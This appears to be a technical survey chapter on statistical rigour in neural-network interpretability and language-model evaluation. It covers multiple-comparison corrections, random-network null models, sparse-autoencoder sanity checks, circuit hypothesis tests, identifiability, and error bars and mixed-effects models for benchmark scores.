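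A stable explanation can also be false. The average squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias, where the bias is the error that remains after averaging the estimate over all possible samples. Resampling measures only the variance. In the example where the output levels off at 1, EAP gives the edge a score of 0 on every prompt, so every bootstrap circuit leaves out an edge that matters. A method that always returned the same ten heads, whatever the data, would have a perfect Jaccard index, and all ten would pass the certification procedure.

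When two analyses find different circuits, researchers can often resolve the disagreement with an intervention for which the circuits imply different results. If one analysis finds A and the other finds B, ablating A and B separately and together will show whether they are redundant. If they are, a complete explanation needs to include both. If ablating A destroys the behaviour and ablating B changes nothing, the analysis that found B was wrong, even if many resamples supported it.

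## Could a wrong explanation pass the same tests?

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where the signal predicted the emotional situations. The error was to test many voxels, the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain, without correcting for the number of tests.

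### A thousand tests

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers who test at the 5% level report a finding whenever the p-value is below 0.05, so about one in twenty tests of something with no effect will produce a false finding. If they test 1,000 components of a network and none affects the behaviour, they should expect 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 false findings. If they test all 32,491 possible edges in GPT-2 Small and none affects the behaviour, they should expect about 1,600.

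The problem remains when some components do matter. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 are involved in the behaviour and the test detects 17 of them. The other 980 produce about 49 false findings, so roughly three-quarters of the published list is wrong.

A Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. The chance of even one false finding is then at most 1,000 × 0.00005, or 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. But the correction also makes real effects easier to miss, because a result now has to be about 4.1 standard errors from zero instead of 2. A component whose true effect is three standard errors would pass the ordinary test 85% of the time but the corrected test only 14% of the time. With four times as many prompts, it would pass the corrected test about 97% of the time.

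### A network that has learned nothing

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues ran a test like the dead salmon study on BERT, an early language model from Google. They gave it random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran it on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. For each sentence, they averaged the activations over all the tokens. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated significantly with whether the review was positive or negative. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not been fitted to.

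Luck could explain some of the correlations, since there were many directions to test, but it is a poor explanation of the probe's success on new sentences. More likely, the probe succeeds because even a random network gives each word its own pattern of activations. The word "dreadful" shifts a sentence's average activations in a particular direction, and the probe can learn that this direction goes with bad reviews. The activations carry information about sentiment, but only because the words do. It would be false to claim that the network has learned to work out sentiment, and correcting for the number of tests would not reveal that error.

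What would catch it is a null model, a comparison case in which the claimed finding should be absent. Méloux and colleagues propose to randomise the network's weights B times, apply the same method to each random network, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1).

One test compares a trained network's score, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness, with the scores of 20 random networks. If the trained network beats all of them, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If one random network scores at least as high, the p-value is 2/21, or 0.095, and the finding is not significant at the 5% level.

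The researchers tried the test on three kinds of probe, with 20 random networks each time. For sentiment, they used 1,000 sentences and the trained BERT. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, although the later layers showed an upward trend. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed, and the effects were much smaller than they had looked against a baseline that always picks the most common label. The last probe, on Pythia-160M, predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. For this one, the researchers kept the trained embeddings, the numbers that represent each token at the start, and randomised only the layers above. The embeddings already contained some geographic information, but the trained layers added more, and by the final layers the trained network clearly outperformed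 the random ones.

The sentiment result doesn't prove that BERT ignores sentiment, since a test with few random networks has little power. With 20 of them, the p-value can't go below 0.048, so no layer could be significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers, which would take at least 239 random networks. The paper's claim that no dead salmon artefacts can remain once all the weights have been randomised is too strong, because a test at the 5% level can still give a false finding in up to one in twenty cases where there is no real effect.

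The choice of null model also determines which claim the test supports. Shuffling the sentiment labels would show whether the activations contain information about sentiment, and the random BERT would probably pass that test. Keeping the trained embeddings, as in the geography test, shows whether the later layers add anything to them. The paper also mentions random rotations of the activations, which would be a sensible comparison for a claim about single neurons but useless for a linear probe, because the probe can undo any rotation and score exactly the same.

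### Readable features from random weights

Sparse autoencoders pass some of their usual tests on random networks too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some of the models were fully trained, some had their weights from before training, and some had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge which marked words in other texts had activated the feature.

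In the larger models, these interpretability scores were similar for trained and random networks. As a control, the researchers gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, so the network's input no longer identified the word. The scores then fell almost to chance. A high score therefore seems to require little more than activations that depend consistently on the word.

A random network can preserve that dependence. If the activations are a sum of a few features, x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, then multiplying them by any matrix W gives

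Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + …

The result is still a sum of the same few features at the same strengths, with only their directions changed. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that a random network may make its activations sparser than its inputs, but they leave open which effect matters more in language models.

The features did differ between trained and untrained networks. In one untrained network, a feature responded to the word "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical equipment and running shoes. Such a feature is easy to describe because it tracks a word regardless of its meaning. The entropy of a feature's activity over tokens measures how widely that activity is spread. It is 0 bits for a feature that responds to a single token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained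 networks but stayed low in untrained ones. Only trained networks had features that responded to many different words and still matched their descriptions.

Heap and colleagues are therefore criticising the average score, which counts "trainers" as a success. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks. They tested only one family of models, and they mention earlier work on chess in which autoencoders extracted far more structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language may be a special case, because its words already correspond to sparse, meaningful concepts.

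### Random parts in the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the directions that rebuild the activations were random and fixed, and in another, the directions that detect features were random and fixed. In the third, "soft-frozen" version, the rebuilding directions started at random and could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. If the usual scores measure how well an autoencoder has learned a network's features, all three versions should score badly.

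The soft-frozen version did nearly as well as an ordinary autoencoder. On Gemma-2-2B, it explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the ordinary one, and its features scored about 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90. The researchers also tested edits such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The soft-frozen version scored 0.73 on these and the ordinary one scored 0.72.

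But this version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 still allows a lot of learning. The versions with fixed parts did worse, explaining 58% and 60% of the variance and scoring roughly 0.6 on edits. Explained variance and editing can therefore distinguish a learned dictionary from a fixed random one, but not from one that has learned under a constraint.

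Choosing the single feature that best predicts a concept, such as the topic of a news story, was a weaker test. In one comparison, an autoencoder with fixed random rebuilding directions scored 0.70, the same as the ordinary autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features, a few will line up with almost any concept by chance. This is the multiple comparisons problem again, since picking the best of 73,728 features amounts to running 73,728 tests and reporting only the best result.

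Another test used artificial data made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and set each autoencoder to the correct numbers of total and active features. When every feature was equally common, three of the four designs explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; one found only 3. TopK, the fourth design, found 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to recover the features, and the other designs had learned a different decomposition. When some features were much rarer than others, as is usual in real models, TopK found 43% and the rest found 7% to 9%, mostly the common ones.

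### Null hypotheses for circuits

For circuits, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns three ideals into statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to get the higher score.
- Independence: after the circuit is removed, the score of what is left should have no relationship with the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any edge from the circuit should change its score more than removing an irrelevant edge would.

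Nobody knows which edges are irrelevant, so the minimality test adds random paths to the circuit and measures the effect of removing edges from those paths. It also applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges tested. The table gives results for six circuits, two of which the researchers built into networks by hand.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
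| Two hand-built circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing a program's documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing between two names | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A failure is more informative than a pass, because each test's null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, and the circuit passes unless there is enough evidence against it. Suppose that a circuit outscores the model on 13 of 20 prompts. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time, so the circuit passes. If it outscores the model on 130 of 200 prompts, the same 65% is strong evidence against equivalence. A circuit can therefore pass because the researchers tested it on too few prompts. The Bonferroni correction also favours the circuit. It guards against wrongly calling an edge unnecessary,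 so testing more edges makes it harder to show that any one of them is unnecessary.

The equivalence test would also accept a circuit that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half, so its result must be read alongside a measure of faithfulness on each prompt.

The same paper offers a more flexible test of whether a circuit is more faithful than a chosen share of random circuits, such as 90%. The test assumes that the circuit falls short of this standard unless the results show otherwise. If the circuit beats 29 random circuits out of 29, the p-value is 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047. But most random circuits hardly work at all, so beating them doesn't show much. The researchers can make the test stricter by drawing the random circuits from a set that is harder to beat.

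### When more data can't help

An explanation that beats every null model can still have a rival that does equally well. In statistics, a model is a family of probability distributions P_θ, one for each value of the unknown parameters θ. It is identifiable if different parameters always give different distributions of the observable data:

if θ ≠ θ′, then P_θ ≠ P_θ′.

Suppose a signal passes through two amplifiers with gains a and b, and we can measure only the input and the output. We find that ab = 12, but the gains could be 2 and 6 or 3 and 4. A million more of these measurements would let us estimate the product more precisely, but we would still learn nothing about a. We could find both gains by taking one measurement between the amplifiers.

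In the salmon paper, Méloux and colleagues apply this to interpretability by treating an explanation as an estimate, which a method calculates from a finite record of the network's activity. To define what it estimates, researchers have to specify the questions it should answer and how often each comes up (μ), the set of explanations they will consider (E), and a measure of error (D). If q(C) is the network's true answer to question q and S_e(q) is the answer that explanation e predicts, the explanation's overall error is

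L(e) = the average of D(q(C), S_e(q)) over questions drawn from μ.

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in E has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researchers have agreed to ignore.

In the hint example, the model answered yes 70% of the time with the remark "I think the answer is yes" and 40% of the time without it. Suppose the remark always came at the end of the prompt. The model might be following the user's opinion, or it might be repeating "yes" when that is the prompt's last word. Both explanations predict 70% and 40%, so they have the same error. Testing 10,000 more prompts of this kind would make the standard error very small but would not help tell the explanations apart. Bootstrap tests would not reveal the problem either, because the remark would also be at the end in every resample.

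If the remark is moved to the beginning, the first explanation still predicts that the model will answer yes 70% of the time, while the second predicts 40%. If the model then answers yes to 14 of 20 prompts, the data are about 40 times as probable under the first explanation. Someone who had considered the two equally likely should now favour the first by about 40 to 1. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting this kind of uncertainty over explanations, so that readers see which other explanations remain plausible as well as the margin of error.

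### Searching a network small enough to search

To see how many rival explanations we should expect, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for all of them in networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example was a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It had learned exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

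One study found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. It then looked for ways to interpret each circuit by reading its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, consistently with their activations. There were 45,543 such interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit. The study also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold their intermediate values. It found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

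These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. In a second network, the researchers checked 56 formulas for XOR and found placements for four. Two of these, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", are logically equivalent and use the same neurons with 0 and 1 swapped. The other two add a redundant check that at least one input is 1. In the same network, one neuron is interpreted sometimes as "not both" and sometimes as "neither". The neuron seems to take three levels, depending on how many inputs are 1, and each interpretation puts the cut-off in a different place. Describing the neuron as counting the ones would cover both, but the search allowed only logic gates.

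Some of the disagreement is real, though. Two different neurons could each fill the role of "at least one", so anyone who says where the network computes it has to choose one or mention both.

Méloux and colleagues then varied the networks and the training to see what would reduce the number of explanations.

- Size made it worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700.
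- Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates. Beyond that, there was no significant change.
- Noise in the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but the total number of interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000.
- Training to a much lower error modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted.
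- Preferring the sparsest explanation didn't single one out either. The researchers also doubt that one extra node is a good enough reason to reject an entirely different account.

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The researchers propose stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network or to give a causal justification for what it leaves out, but they did not test whether these criteria would leave only one explanation.

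Nobody can run this search on a language model. In a somewhat larger network that classified handwritten zeros and ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Larger networks have more places where an explanation could fit, but they also do many things at once, and the experiment with several gates suggests that this could reduce the number of valid explanations. We therefore don't know how scale affects the number of rival explanations. That number also depends on how freely researchers can match activations to variables, since almost any algorithm fits when the matching is unrestricted.

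### One true mechanism or a useful model?

Researchers disagree about whether rival explanations are a problem. On the realist view, a network has one true mechanism and interpretability research should find it, so if several explanations score perfectly, the tests are too weak. Papers about circuits often seem to assume this view when they announce "the circuit" for a task, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend it openly. On the pragmatic view, an explanation is a model built for a purpose, and it is good enough if it predicts what the network will do and helps people control it. The salmon paper takes the pragmatic view, but adds that once researchers have fixed the questions, the permitted explanations and the measure of error, there is a fact about which explanation is best.

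Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that patching activations along a chosen direction can switch on a normally dormant pathway. The output then changes as predicted, even though the explanation misdescribes how the network usually works. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that such an explanation still lets people predict and manipulate the network. A realist would call the explanation false because it relies on the dormant pathway. A pragmatist can use it to steer the network without accepting it as a description of what the network does when nobody intervenes.

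If two explanations make the same predictions for every input and intervention, a pragmatist has no reason to choose between them, except perhaps convenience. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. A realist may insist that there is still a fact about which explanation is right, but no experiment on the network could reveal it.

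It matters more when the explanations disagree on new inputs, as the two accounts of the user's remark do when the remark is moved to the beginning of the prompt. For a realist, at least one of them was false even while its predictions were coming true. The disagreement shows which experiment to run, but the explanation that passes is still provisional, because a third might make the same predictions on these prompts. Until someone runs the experiment, a realist should not claim to know the mechanism.

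A pragmatist must first decide whether the explanation is meant to cover the new inputs. If an application always puts the user's remark at the end, both explanations remain equally good, and the shorter one will do. If the remark could appear anywhere, the new prompts belong in the test, and one explanation will do worse. This position is reasonable if the researchers state the intended inputs before testing. If they choose them only after seeing where an explanation fails, they can exclude the failures and defend almost any explanation.

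Realists and pragmatists will usually run the same experiment if they can test the new prompts. Sometimes they can't, for instance because the inputs will arise only after the model is in use. Neither side can then choose between the two explanations based on their success on the old prompts. A realist may look inside the network for evidence about which explanation is true, and a pragmatist has reason to look there too, because they still need a prediction about the new inputs. If that evidence doesn't separate the explanations, anyone relying on the model should plan for a yes rate of either 40% or 70%.

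## When is a gap between two evaluation scores more than noise?

Suppose two language models answer the same 500 questions, and model A gets 70% right while model B gets 73%. B may be better at whatever the questions test, or the models may be equally good and B was lucky. Gaps of this size often decide rankings on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers usually print the highest score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead could be chance. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* how to run such tests with methods that other sciences have used for decades.

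### What can move a score

At least five things can change a model's score without changing its ability, and rerunning the benchmark reduces the error from only some of them.

| Source of variation | Do repeated runs reduce it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | No | More questions, or comparing models on the same ones |
| Random sampling of answers | Yes | Reading the answer's probability directly |
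| Prompt wording | Only if the wording changes between runs | – |
| Grader error | Only the part that varies from one grading to the next | Checking grades against human judgements |
| Training seed | No | Training the model several times |

In an invented example, model A's answers to 500 questions have a variance of 0.21, of which 0.07 comes from some questions being harder than others and 0.14 from random sampling. If A answers every question K times, the variance of its average score is (0.07 + 0.14/K)/500. The standard error is 2.0 percentage points with one answer per question and 1.3 with ten. Even with unlimited answers it would be 1.2, because the 500 questions might be slightly easier than others of the same kind.

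Suppose that rewording the instructions typically moves the whole score by 2 points. With ten answers to one wording, the true standard error is 2.4 points, although the formula above still gives 1.3. Splitting the ten answers evenly among five wordings lowers the true standard error to 1.6.

A grader's mistakes can create a gap between two equally accurate models. Suppose models A and B both answer 70% of questions correctly, and an automated grader accepts 95% of the right answers from either. If it also accepts 10% of A's wrong answers and 20% of B's, because B writes more confidently, A scores 69.5% and B scores 72.5%. Using the same grader again won't remove this gap, and adding questions will only make it look more certain.

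The choice of questions counts as noise only when a score is meant to apply beyond those questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which presents a February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's own questions, so it is uncertain only because the model's answers to the same question can vary. Generalized accuracy is performance on all questions of the same kind. Most claims about a model's ability require generalized accuracy, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

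### The standard error of an accuracy

As in the hint example, the standard error for n independent questions and an accuracy p is √(p(1 − p)/n). This gives 2.05 points for model A and 1.99 for model B. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so A's runs from about 66% to 74%.

The formula is wrong when questions come in groups. Suppose that the 500 questions are about 100 short passages, with five questions each, and a model either understands a passage and gets all five right or gets all five wrong. The benchmark then contains only 100 independent results, and A's standard error is 4.6 points. Miller's correction covers the cases in between:

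clustered standard error = √(SE² + C/n²).

SE is the uncorrected standard error. To get C, we take every pair of different questions in the same group, subtract the overall average from each score, multiply the two results, and add up the products, counting each pair in both orders. C is positive if a model tends to get the questions in a group right or wrong together. Miller applied the correction to results from Anthropic's models.

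| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Uncorrected error | Clustered error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (maths problems in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its score is much less certain.

The formula also fails on very small benchmarks. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the standard error is zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty about its true accuracy. With 19 out of 20, the 95% interval runs from 85% to 105%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals are wrong. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution.) They simulated 80,000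 sets of results with known true accuracies and between 3 and 100 questions in each. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals missed the true accuracy 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Bootstrap intervals also did badly, as did Miller's correction on small benchmarks with grouped questions.

For independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval includes every true accuracy that would make the observed score unsurprising. For a score of 20 out of 20 it runs from 84% to 100%, and for 19 out of 20 from 76% to 99%. The choice of method matters for specialised tests with a few dozen expensive questions, and for large benchmarks that developers break down into small categories, but it hardly matters with 500 questions and scores near 70%.

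### Comparing models question by question

If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is √(2.05² + 1.99²), or 2.85 points. The 3-point gap is about 1.05 standard errors, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 29% of the time.

But both models answered the same questions, so we can compare them question by question. Suppose they differ on 45 questions, of which B alone gets 30 right and A alone gets 15.

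| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 335 | 15 |
| A wrong | 30 | 120 |

B's score minus A's is 1 on 30 questions, −1 on 15 and 0 on the rest. This difference has an average of 0.03 and a variance of 45/500 − 0.03² = 0.089. The standard error is √(0.089/500), or 1.33 points, so the same gap is now about 2.2 standard errors. Equally good models would split 45 disagreements at least this unevenly about 4% of the time.

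The paired comparison is more sensitive because the 455 questions on which the models agree no longer add noise. If the models' results had been unrelated, the expected number of disagreements would have been about 204, and pairing would not have made the comparison more sensitive.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. When each model answers each question once, the variance of the per-question difference between two models is usually close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's answers at accuracy p. At 70% accuracy, that means about 105 disagreements in 500 questions, and a gap of 3 points is only about 1.5 standard errors. Forty-five disagreements would therefore be unusually few for two unrelated models, though plausible for two versions of the same model.

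The more gaps are tested, the larger each one must be to count as more than noise. A ranking of 20 models has 19 gaps between neighbours, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them requires a gap of about 3 standard errors. The gap between A and B is smaller than that. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these calculations, reanalysed one public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours were not significant after correction.

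A gap that isn't significant may still be real, because the benchmark may be too small to detect it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% level, we need about

n = 7.85 × V/δ²

questions, where V is the variance of the difference on a single question. For a gap of 3 points, this is about 780 questions if the models disagree as rarely as A and B do, and about 1,830 if they disagree as often as Wang's typical pair. Miller's own example gives 969, and he suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions. The example contains a slip. Two scores that each have a variance of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5 have a difference with a variance of 1/12, but he uses 1/9. The correct answer is about 730. However, the example also assumes that answers involve no random sampling, so 1,000 questions will often be too few when they do.

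### Asking the same question again

Miller also calculates how much answering each question more than once can reduce the noise in a score. If a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, differences in difficulty contribute 1/12 to the variance and random sampling contributes 1/6. Answering each question twice lowers the variance of the average score by a third, answering four times halves it, and no number of repeats can lower it by more than two-thirds.

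We have to average the repeated answers to each question before calculating a standard error, because they don't add new questions. *scBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that analyse gene activity in single cells, averages three runs of each of its 394 tasks. In Miller's evenly spread case, treating the 1,182 results as independent would give a standard error of 1.5 points instead of the correct 1.9.

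Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. On a true-or-false test, a model at temperature zero always gives the answer it finds more likely, so a 0.6 chance of being right becomes 1 and a 0.4 chance becomes 0. If the chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this removes the sampling noise but raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, leaving the total unchanged. The average can also change. If the chances are spread evenly between one-third and 1, the expected score rises from 67% to 75%. Wang found a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Sampling noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

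Asking each question several times helps most when we compare two models on the same questions. Similar models tend to do badly on the same ones, so differences in difficulty largely cancel when we subtract one score from the other. The randomness in the models' answers doesn't cancel, but averaging over repeated answers reduces it. Wang found that on most benchmarks, this randomness added more noise to paired differences than the choice of questions did.

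| Method | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed for significance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

A benchmark that could barely separate models 11 points apart can therefore detect much smaller gaps without adding problems. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, and he did not correct for grouped questions, so the improvement may be smaller on other benchmarks.

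Repeated runs are also easy to misuse. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 tasks for AI agents, because its confidence intervals cover only the variation between runs. They show how much the score would change if the same agent tried the same tasks again, but most readers want to know how it would do on other tasks. The spread of a few total scores is also a poor estimate of the variation between runs. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, calculating the variance for each question and then combining the results gave an estimate whose own variance was about 1/500 as large.

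### Noise from training

A researcher comparing training datasets also has to allow for randomness in training, which someone choosing between two finished models can ignore. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied whether small models can show which of 25 training datasets will work best for a larger one. They used models with 60 million to 750 million parameters that an earlier project had trained on each dataset. They measured decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs in which the dataset that produced the better small model also produced the better model at about a billion parameters.

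Their measure of a benchmark's usefulness is

signal-to-noise ratio = (highest score − lowest score)/(standard deviation over the last few checkpoints),

with both parts divided by an average score. The highest and lowest scores come from different models of similar size, and checkpoints are copies of a single model saved during training. In the last 30 checkpoints of one run, the score on a science test, ARC Challenge, varied over a range of 1.7 points. The signal-to-noise ratio explained 63% of the variance in decision accuracy between benchmarks, whereas signal or noise alone explained little.

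Heineman and colleagues tested whether variation between checkpoints can stand in for other training noise. They trained ten models that differed only in their starting weights and ten that differed only in the order of their data. Benchmarks that varied more between checkpoints also varied more between these models, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86. Comparing checkpoints can therefore identify noisy benchmarks with little compute, but a high correlation doesn't show that the two kinds of noise are equally large.

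Changing the measure often helped more than adding questions. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, small models rarely produce a correct program, so their scores hardly differ. Scoring each model by the probability it gave to the correct program raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 2.0 to 41.8, and decision accuracy with 150-million-parameter models from 68% to 95%.

They also found that keeping only the 16 subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios in MMLU, a 57-subject exam, raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. They suggest that noisy subjects may have more errors in their answer keys, since 10 of the 20 subjects with the most errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But about 7 would overlap by chance, so this is weak evidence.

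Variation in score between checkpoints doesn't reflect the choice of questions, because every checkpoint answers the same ones. The ordinary standard error accounts for the choice of questions but not for variation from training. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed and, on one question-answering benchmark, found statistically significant differences between them more often than chance would predict. A significant gap on that benchmark therefore shows that one trained model is better than another, but not that its training method is better.

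### Mixed-effects models

When researchers vary the model, the question and the wording together, a single statistical model can estimate all the effects at once. A mixed-effects model for right and wrong answers might have the form

log(p/(1 − p)) = ability of the model + ease of the question + effect of the wording.

Here p is the chance of a right answer and the logarithm is natural. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on an average question, 50% on a question with an ease of −1 and 88% on one with an ease of 1. The abilities are fixed effects, which the researchers estimate for each model they want to compare. The question and wording terms are random effects, which the researchers treat as draws from a normal distribution whose variance they estimate. This lets them generalise to questions and wordings they haven't tried.

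*TRIAGE* (2024), a test of medical decisions in mass-casualty emergencies, put every question to each model in nine versions, combining three prompts with three styles of syntax. Its mixed-effects analysis includes random effects for question and syntax, and allows a question to be harder for some models than for others. These differences matter when comparing models, because a question that is equally hard for all of them doesn't affect their ranking. But three styles are very few for estimating how much syntax matters in general, whatever form the analysis takes.

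NIST tried mixed-effects models on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to simple averages but had narrower confidence intervals. The extra precision depends on assumptions, such as how difficulty is distributed, which evaluators can partly check against the data.

The variances can also differ between sets of questions with similar average scores. A group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about tables of penguins and on reasoning tasks about logical fallacies. The penguin questions differed a lot from one another, but the models tended to do consistently well or badly on any given one, so adding more questions would reduce the noise most. More answers per question would help most with the fallacies, because those questions were more alike and the models were less consistent on each one.

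NIST recommends that evaluators state which accuracy they are estimating, choose a statistical model explicitly and disclose its assumptions. It calls mixed-effects models "one promising approach" and says that no single formula suits every evaluation. A companion document covers evaluation from choosing a benchmark to reporting results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it in January 2026 as a draft of voluntary practices, open for comment until the end of March.

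Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, use a mixed-effects model to decide what an evaluation needs more of. They analysed 22 benchmarks for AI agents, whose scores also depend on the harness, the software around the model. Reliability, in their sense, is the share of the variation in models' scores that reflects lasting differences between the models:

reliability = M/(M + T/n + H/h + R/(nh)).

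M is the variance between models, T is the variance from tasks that favour particular models, H is the variance from harnesses that do so, and R is the remaining variance. As the number of tasks, n, grows, the terms divided by n approach zero, but H/h remains, where h is the number of harnesses. If M is 1, H is 0.5 and there are two harnesses, reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, however many tasks the researchers add.

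In the real data, adding unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by less than 0.1. For ranking models across a broad range of work, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. The estimates of H are uncertain because nine of the benchmarks had only two or three harnesses each.

### A precise measurement of the wrong ability

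Suppose a medical exam has 10,000 multiple-choice questions, and the longest option is the right one 60% of the time. A model that knows no medicine but always picks the longest option will score about 60%, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. It will score significantly higher than a model that knows the answers to half the questions and gets the rest wrong. Adding more questions from the same source would only confirm this result.

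The standard error describes how much the score would change with another sample of similar questions. It doesn't show whether the questions measure the ability in the test's name, which is called construct validity. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to define the ability before testing, explain why the tasks require it, inspect the questions by hand, and compare automated grades with human ones on a representative sample. It also warns that a model may score higher because it saw the questions in training, which the standard error wouldn't reveal either.

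NIST's analysis includes GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions whose difficulty labels may be wrong. The question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 models. The writers may have misjudged the difficulty, or different questions may be hard for people and for models. In the second case, a model that correctly answers the questions people find hardest may not have the knowledge those people would need.

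Making a benchmark less noisy can make it less valid. The 16 MMLU subjects that best separate small models give a more reliable ranking, but MMLU is supposed to test knowledge of 57 subjects. If the discarded subjects include law, the new score doesn't measure knowledge of law, however small its standard error.

Evaluators can check whether a test predicts performance at work by comparing test scores with that performance across several models. The sample size is the number of models. With ten models and a correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.05 to 0.89, even if every model answered 10,000 questions.

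## What would explain an evaluation score?

A score of 73% shows how often a model answered correctly, but not which new questions it will get right or what would raise the score to 90%. Explanations that address these points can be judged by the same criteria as explanations of networks, starting with whether there is a simple mapping from a question to the model's chance of success. A score usually measures a whole system, so the explanation may have to cover the harness as well as the model.

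### Ability and difficulty

Item response theory, which comes from the study of human exams, uses the same curve as the mixed-effects model in the previous section, with an ability θ for each model and a difficulty b for each question:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

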